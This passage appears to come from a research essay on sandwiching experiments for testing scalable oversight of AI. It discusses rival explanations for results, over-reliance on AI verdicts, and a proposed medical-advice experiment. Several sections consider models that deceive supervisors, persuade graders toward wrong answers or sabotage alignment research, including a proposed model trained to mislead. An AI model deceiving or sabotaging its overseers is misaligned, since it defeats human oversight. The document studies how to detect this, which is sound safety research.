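In most sandwiching experiments, the experts are less exposed than these participants were, because they score the answers without talking to the model. They may still read its explanations, and a persuasive one could affect their verdict. Researchers could measure this effect by showing some experts only the answers and others the same answers with the model's arguments, and by including answers known to be wrong. Limits on argument length, which many debate experiments already impose, would probably reduce the AI's advantage, but they would also rule out the long arguments that some true answers need.

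## What a closed gap would and would not show

Suppose laypeople work with an AI model on a set of medical questions and score as well as doctors. The fraction of the gap closed is then 1, the result researchers hope for. The oversight method may have worked, but at least five other explanations fit the same score.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

| Possible reason for the match | Comparison that would test it | Expected result if this is the reason |
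|---|---|---|
| The oversight method works | The same kind of people and the same model, with and without the method | Scores fall without the method |
| The model was already as good as the doctors, and people accepted its answers | The model alone, on the same questions | The model alone also matches the doctors |
| The test questions were in the model's training data | Equally hard questions written after the training data ends | The match disappears on the new questions |
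| Participants learned from seeing the correct answers | A group that never sees them | Only the group that sees them matches the doctors |
| The gold labels contain the model's own errors | Labels checked against a proof, a laboratory result or independent experts | The score falls when the labels are corrected |
| Researchers tried many methods and kept the one that matched | One more run of that method, with new questions and new people | The score falls back |

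Several of these can be true at once, so researchers need all of the comparisons.

The protocol lets the model learn from medical textbooks, but a model that has trained on the test can reproduce the answers from memory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training cutoff. Researchers would still have to confirm that new questions are as hard as old ones, for example by checking that laypeople and doctors, working unassisted, each score the same on both sets. The new questions also go out of date, because the next model may have trained on them.

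Testing many methods can make a worthless one appear to work, and it exaggerates the best method's score. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers test each on its own set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4 points, and the best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high. The best method would therefore score about 87%. If doctors also score 87%, the gap would appear closed, even though the method would score about 80% on a new set of questions.

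### When people defer to the model

In sandwiching, the model has to be better at the task than the people supervising it, which creates the conditions for deference. Research on human–AI teams suggests that people add little in this situation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The team beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

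Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that used the same interface and AI systems that were right 73% of the time. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

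Most of those experiments predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse newer studies that used generative AI, and found the same pattern. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

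Neither analysis covered debate or other oversight methods, but both suggest that assisted people often outperform unassisted people and much less often outperform a better-informed model.

Some algebra shows why it also becomes harder as models improve. Let m be the model's accuracy, w the share of its right answers that people wrongly reject, and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then

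team accuracy = m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c

A team of people and a model is more accurate than the model alone only if c is greater than w × m/(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and w is the share of its right answers that they reject. If people reject 2% of the right answers, they must correct more than 6% of the wrong ones when the model's accuracy is 75%, and more than 38% when it is 95%.

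### The fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how to divide work between people and AI and what people should see of the AI's reasoning. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Participants recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. The gold label was the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking.

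An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. That verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for their majority vote.

The researchers then picked out the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

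Next, they tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, with about 72 participants for each and another group working unaided. Participants judged sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. The table gives their individual accuracy (%) on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least certain. The figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the other published numbers.

| What participants saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
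|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45* |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It occurred when people saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning, with or without the AI's confidence, and when they saw only the verdict and the confidence. The verdict alone had no statistically significant effect of this kind.

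Only the display of search results and quotations without conclusions significantly improved overall accuracy. A one-turn debate, with a full case for each verdict, avoided over-reliance, but people's accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. This was a weak test of debate because the model had no training in arguing both sides and participants had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display.

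With quotations, a larger group of participants and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%. This is an example of people improving on a model that is better than they are overall, but two of the rival explanations may account for part of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results. The larger group also included people who had already taken part. In a later round, experienced participants with no AI help brought the combined system to 90.3%, so practice may explain some of the apparent benefit of quotations. In that round, quotations no longer helped, and the full display with confidence made people less accurate than they were when working alone.

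On the other 1,638 sentences, the combined system uses the AI's verdicts. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of them, more than half of its roughly 236 errors. Assigning sentences according to the AI's confidence raises average accuracy but leaves the AI's confident errors unsupervised.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Two groups can make the same number of mistakes with very different consequences. A doctor's errors might mostly be choices between two similar antibiotics, while an assisted layperson's might include a fatal drug interaction. Researchers could ask experts to mark the dangerous wrong answers in advance and count them separately. But a group that makes no dangerous errors in n independent cases could still have a true rate of up to about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 3% after 100 questions. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000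 takes about 30,000 questions with no such errors.

Supervisors of a superhuman system would also have to know, without an answer key, when they are right. A group that is right 80% of the time and can identify its doubtful answers may be safer than one that is right 90% of the time and can't, because the first group can avoid acting on the doubtful ones. In the 2022 experiment, even votes at maximum confidence were wrong more than 10% of the time. A useful test would ask participants which answers they would act on and score those separately.

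People's expectations about the model can distort this judgement before any oversight begins. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The person may already know what the model will claim, and may believe the claim because the model has been right about so much else. An experiment in which participants do not know which answer the model prefers would not reveal this problem.

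People can reject a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the error. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations where the model's direct answer was wrong but the participant then chose the right one. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In four, participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and in six they learned nothing useful. One participant already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by consulting an outside source. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

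Only 56% of these successes came from the kind of questioning the experiment was meant to test. Much of that questioning relied on spotting inconsistencies, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model that was consistently wrong. Researchers could ask participants to identify the error, then compare their explanations with expert labels such as those in the FindTheFlaws datasets.

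### Whether failure tells more than success

A sandwiching experiment is in most ways easier than supervising a superhuman system, because the model is weaker, usually has no reason to deceive, and works on problems that humans can solve. Failure in the experiment therefore seems more informative than success. A method that fails there would presumably also fail in the harder case, but one that succeeds might still fail with a superhuman system.

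This holds only if the experiment tested the method fairly. Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a method would work on a superhuman system. A method that would work passes a sound experiment 95% of the time, and one that wouldn't still passes 60% of the time, for one of the other reasons in the first table. The first row below shows the updated probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule. In the second row, half of all experiments fail regardless of the method, because participants are careless or the model is weak. In the third, every experiment is sound, and better controls reduce the chance that a bad method passes to 20%.

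| Kind of experiment | Chance the method works, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with few controls | 40% | 5% |
| Half fail whatever the method | 40% | 24% |
| Sound, with good controls | 67% | 3% |

In the first row, failure changes the estimate much more than success does. In the second, success changes it slightly more, because a spoiled experiment can produce a false failure but not a false success. In the third, success changes it more in percentage points. Which result changes the estimate more therefore depends on how well researchers run the experiment, although the inputs here are only illustrative.

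An unlucky or careless choice of participants could make a good method look useless. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, ten extra people researched the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the assisted groups, but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main study. *AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. The people who oversee a superhuman system would presumably be carefully selected and trained.

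Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the failures so far. Recchia and colleagues offered their second wave of participants $15 for each correct answer on most questions, but these participants still became more confident in the model's wrong answers during their research. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts and reasoning.

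A weak model can also produce a misleading failure. If the method depends on the model finding good arguments, using a model that can't find them doesn't test the method. In 2023, judges did no better with debaters based on GPT-4 than with consultancy, but a year later, debate with better debaters did give judges an advantage.

Researchers can check for both problems by including some errors that any attentive participant should catch using the method, and by giving experts the same help from the model. If participants miss the easy errors, the problem may be the participants or their instructions. If even experts can't use the model's arguments to find an error, the model's help is probably too poor. A failure is strong evidence against the method when neither problem is present and the cause would remain with stronger models. One such cause is people looking only for evidence that confirms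 the model's answer.

### What must hold for success to carry over

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a closely related inference. Developers might train an AI agent on tasks that people can check and hope that it also does well on tasks they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design new ones. The paper says that this rests on three claims:

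1. Good performance on the checkable task reliably indicates good performance on the real one.
2. This remains true when the system moves from training to actual use.
3. The performance itself also survives that move.

In sandwiching, the performance of an oversight method that people and a model use together has to carry over from a checkable task to the real one. The checkable task might be laypeople supervising a model's medical advice, with doctors as the reference. The real task would be doctors supervising advice that no doctor could check.

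The first claim then means that methods which help laypeople should also help doctors oversee a superhuman model. It fails if the method depends on something that only the easier task provides. For instance, a method that works by finding decisive quotations in a story may be useless when no quotation settles the question. This claim is the hardest to test because nobody can score the real task. The paper says that testing it would require either a theory that reliably predicts how performance generalises or a better way to evaluate the real task. The main candidate for a better evaluation is scalable oversight, which the sandwiching experiment was meant to validate.

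The second claim can fail because training changes which errors the model makes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and supervisors can catch 90 of them. Developers train the model on the supervisors' verdicts, which removes 81 of the errors they can catch and none of the others. The model now makes 19 errors, but the supervisors catch 9 of them, or 47%, so their verdicts are a much worse guide to its accuracy than they were before training. In most sandwiching experiments, participants don't retrain the model, so this effect can't appear.

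For the third claim to hold, supervisors must do as well at work as they did in the study. A participant who spends 20 minutes on each of 48 questions may be far more careful than an employee with thousands of answers to review, nearly all of them correct.

The paper presents its second and third claims as less worrying, because developers can keep training a system on data from actual use. That remedy is harder to apply to the oversight of superhuman AI, because experts who can correct a failing method in the laboratory may not notice when it starts to fail on a superhuman system's answers.

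### The case for treating success as real evidence

These objections would apply to almost any test done in safer conditions than the real ones, but such tests can still be informative. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* itself recommends testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't.

The best argument for sandwiching is Cotra's, which relies on success in several subjects and at several levels of ability rather than one result. In the earlier example, one success raised the estimate from 30% to 40%. Five successes would raise it to 81% if they were independent, meaning that a bad method that passed one test by luck would be no more likely to pass another.

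But experiments usually share some weaknesses. If none of the five models tried to mislead anyone, a method that works only on honest models could pass all five experiments. In the extreme case where the five results always come out alike, they provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 40%. The paper describes the same problem in research papers that all rely on one mistaken assumption. Five experiments therefore provide more evidence if they differ in the model, its incentives and the kind of error, as well as in subject.

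A second argument is that the method may not have to work far beyond the level of human experts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), recommends first building AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, then using it to help with everything beyond that. People could evaluate its work without having to judge a superintelligence. He is optimistic about research that experiments can test, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could then run many more tests of oversight methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it, and where experts already disagree about which work is good.

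Under this plan, a closed gap would be useful even if it were evidence only for oversight slightly beyond what today's experts can check. The plan would still depend on the automated researchers not sabotaging their work, and most sandwiching experiments don't test for sabotage.

### A more informative experiment

An experiment on medical advice could address most of the rival explanations together.

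- **Method.** Researchers develop the method on one set of questions. They then publish it, along with their planned analysis, and run it once on a second set that nobody on the team has used.
- **Questions and labels.** Experts write the questions after the model's training data ends. Other experts answer them without seeing the key, and a further group reviews every disagreement, including confident disagreements by the model. Any correction applies to everyone's scores.
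- **Participants.** Laypeople, medical students, junior doctors and specialists take part. Within each group, chance decides who uses the method, who simply talks to the model and who works alone. All get the same amount of practice on other questions, and nobody sees the answers to the test questions.
- **Model.** Some participants work with a model trained to be helpful, and others with one whose training rewarded it for getting people to accept wrong answers. Participants don't know which they have.
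- **Scores.** Researchers compare each group with the model alone as well as with the experts. They also count dangerous errors, score the answers that participants would act on, and check whether participants rejected wrong answers for the right reason.

The misleading model is a harder test than a consultant instructed to defend a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues describe a related baseline from earlier work, in which a model chooses which side to argue and training rewards it for convincing the evaluator. They agree this baseline would be harder to beat than the untrained version they used, which their participants already failed to beat.

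Such an experiment would be expensive. It would need about 700 independent answers in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90%. At GPQA's cost of roughly $270 per question, 700 new questions would cost about $190,000, not including payments to participants.

The pattern across groups would be more useful than any single score. If the method makes up for missing expertise, the groups should end with similar scores despite starting far apart. If it mainly helps people apply what they already know, the laypeople should stay well behind. If the model was better than the specialists, their position would be the closest to that of people overseeing a superhuman system. Their colleagues' opinions could not then serve as gold labels, so the researchers would need cases where later evidence, such as a tissue sample or the course of the disease, settled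 the answer.
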